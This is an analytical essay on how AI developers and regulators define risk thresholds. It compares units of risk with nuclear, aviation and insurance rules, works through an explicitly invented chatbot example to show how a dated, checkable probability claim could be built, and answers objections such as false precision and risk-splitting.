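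Later work found that company limits still mostly lacked numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Jackson and colleagues make the same complaint about "meaningful uplift", a phrase that companies use for help with biological weapons. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for testable limits that link measurable probabilities to harms.

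*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed attempt at such a number. It uses Murray and colleagues' method to estimate the yearly damage from each kind of cyberattack, subtracts the damage that would have happened without AI, and adjusts the result for how the developer releases the model. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of damage a year. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them.

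Anterola and colleagues stress that these inputs are illustrative. They chose the adjustments for each form of release themselves, and the calculation is based on an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They also set the benefits of AI for cyber defence to zero. They found too little evidence to give any figure for biological weapons.

Their proposed trigger is simpler and doesn't use a yearly figure. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing limit. In tests from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed its model as crossing a threshold and added safeguards. Mythos Preview crossed no formal threshold, because Anthropic's policy no longer had one for cyberattacks.

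The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety rules, reproduced in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, require developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimates can be words such as "unlikely" and "high". Developers must also divide each major risk into measurable tiers of capability and decide which tiers are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own tolerance but must fix it in advance, so they can't relax it when a release is due.

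The table compares the units of these rules with those of other industries.

| Rule or proposal | What it limits or defines | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear limits | Risk of death to a member of the public | One plant for one year |
| US aviation limit | Catastrophic failures | One flight-hour |
| Solvency II | Chance that losses exceed capital | One insurer for one year |
| Company safety policies | Mostly what a model can do | One model |
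| EU Code of Practice | Capability tiers chosen by the developer | One model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | One incident, with no probability |
| Anterola and colleagues' cyber calculation | Expected extra damage | One year and one form of release |

None of the AI rules in the table sets a yearly limit. A thousand frauds of $1 million each in one year would reach Anterola and colleagues' yearly benchmark of $1 billion, but each would fall far below SB 53's threshold for a single incident.

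The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable yearly chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which implies a current risk of about 0.1% a year. The same article quotes company leaders who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 25%, without stating a period. At 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk would take nearly 290 years to reach 25%. If the 25% applied to the next ten years, the yearly risk would be 2.8%, which is millions of times Russell's limit.

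### What would make a claim checkable?

An end date makes a probability estimate clearer, but isn't enough on its own. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at greater than 10%. This estimate specifies the event and the period, but gives only a lower bound for the probability.

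In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misaligned AI would end people's ordinary lives within a year by killing, enslaving or incidentally harming them (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*). The event he described could be anything from extinction to serious disruption, so people could disagree a year later about whether it had happened.

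For example, the claim that a new chatbot carries the risk of "a once-in-1,000-years AI failure" leaves out details that the table supplies. Every entry in the table is invented.

| Element | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Event and threshold | One incident with more than 50 deaths that would not have happened without weapon instructions from the chatbot |
| Dates | Instructions given between 1 January and 30 June 2027, with deaths by the end of 2030 |
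| Version and safeguards | Version 3.1 with the January filters, available only through the company's own service |
| Assumed usage | 400 billion queries |
| Failure rate | 1 in a billion queries produces usable instructions (the true rate could be three times higher or lower) |
| Chance that a failure leads to the event | 1 in 800,000 (could be ten times higher or lower) |
| Changes that cancel the estimate | A new version, weaker filters, new tools, usage above 400 billion, or more than 200 failures in a month |

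The expected number of failures is 400 billion × 1 in a billion, or 400. Dividing by 800,000 gives a 0.05% chance of the event from six months of use. That is equivalent to 0.1% for a full year, which is where "once in 1,000 years" comes from. If the two ranges each have a 90% chance of containing the true value and their errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 13 in either direction. With a constant denominator, the claim becomes:

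> If version 3.1 receives 400 billion queries between 1 January and 30 June 2027, there is about a 5 in 10,000 chance (90% range: 0.4 to 64 in 10,000) that its weapon instructions will lead to an incident that kills more than 50 people by the end of 2030. This estimate no longer applies if the company changes the model, its filters or its tools, if usage exceeds 400 billion queries, or if monitors find more than 200 failures in a month.

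The range also changes the headline figure. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average probability is about 17 in 10,000, because the high values raise it more than the low ones lower it. Someone who needs a single probability should use that average, which corresponds to once in 300 years rather than once in 1,000.

Waiting for a catastrophe would take too long to test this claim. If 20 companies each published such a statement twice a year, and the probability of 5 in 10,000 were correct every time, the first catastrophe would take 50 years on average. But outsiders could check the inputs much sooner. The company should see about 67 failures a month, so if an independent evaluator found 300 in January, the estimate would be discredited by February. This check requires a monitor that catches most failures. The 1 in 800,000 would remain a judgement, and readers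 can see that it contributes most of the uncertainty.

A company could make more of its forecast testable by publishing estimates of how often AI failures will kill one person, 50 people and 1,000 people. Regulators in other industries plot such figures on an *F/N diagram*, with the number of deaths on one axis and the frequency on the other. The estimates for small incidents could prove wrong within a year or two, but even if they were accurate, the estimate for 1,000 deaths could still be wrong.

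The EU Code already requires much of this information. Before release, a developer must write a report that describes the model's versions and expected use, justifies the remaining risk, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if changes in capabilities, use or safeguards undermine the justification. If such a change is deliberate, the update must come before the change is released. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code doesn't require a probability with dates. The full reports go to the regulator, the European AI Office, so outsiders would have to rely on whatever summary the company publishes.

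### Three objections

The first is false precision, because "5 in 10,000" looks like a measurement even when one of its inputs is a guess. The range partly addresses this, as do the broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend. But a range can span the regulator's limit. If the limit were 10 in 10,000, the invented chatbot would pass on its central estimate and fail on its average, so the regulator would have to say in advance which figure counts. Koessler and colleagues think that risk estimates should inform such decisions but not settle them until the methods improve. For example, crossing a limit could require a company to notify its regulator or run more tests. In some cases, the best entry for the probability may be "unknown", as Anterola and colleagues found with biological weapons.

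Fixing a limit beforehand stops a company from deciding afterwards that its risk is acceptable, but it also gives the company more reason to make its estimate low. If a risk depends on five steps, lowering the estimated probability of each by 30% reduces the total to about a sixth of its true value. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or make their own, and that companies ask different assessors about different steps. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily adjust the total to meet the limit. Each assessor must still assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, or multiplying the probabilities will give the wrong total.

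Companies can also meet a limit on risk by splitting the risk into parts that each fall under the limit. If ten kinds of attack each have a risk just under 1 in 10,000, their combined risk is about 1 in 1,000. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI limit could likewise cover all the versions a company releases in a year.

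Another way to lower the figure is to count only the risk a model adds beyond what competitors' products already pose. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards slip across the industry, since each new model makes the next one's added risk look smaller. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for instance, compares the help a model gives with the help available from tools in 2021.

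People will probably remember "once in 1,000 years" and never read a table of conditions. The short version could instead be a probability with an end date, such as "about 5 in 10,000 from use up to June 2027". This is nearly as brief, and anyone who reads it in 2028 can see that it has expired.
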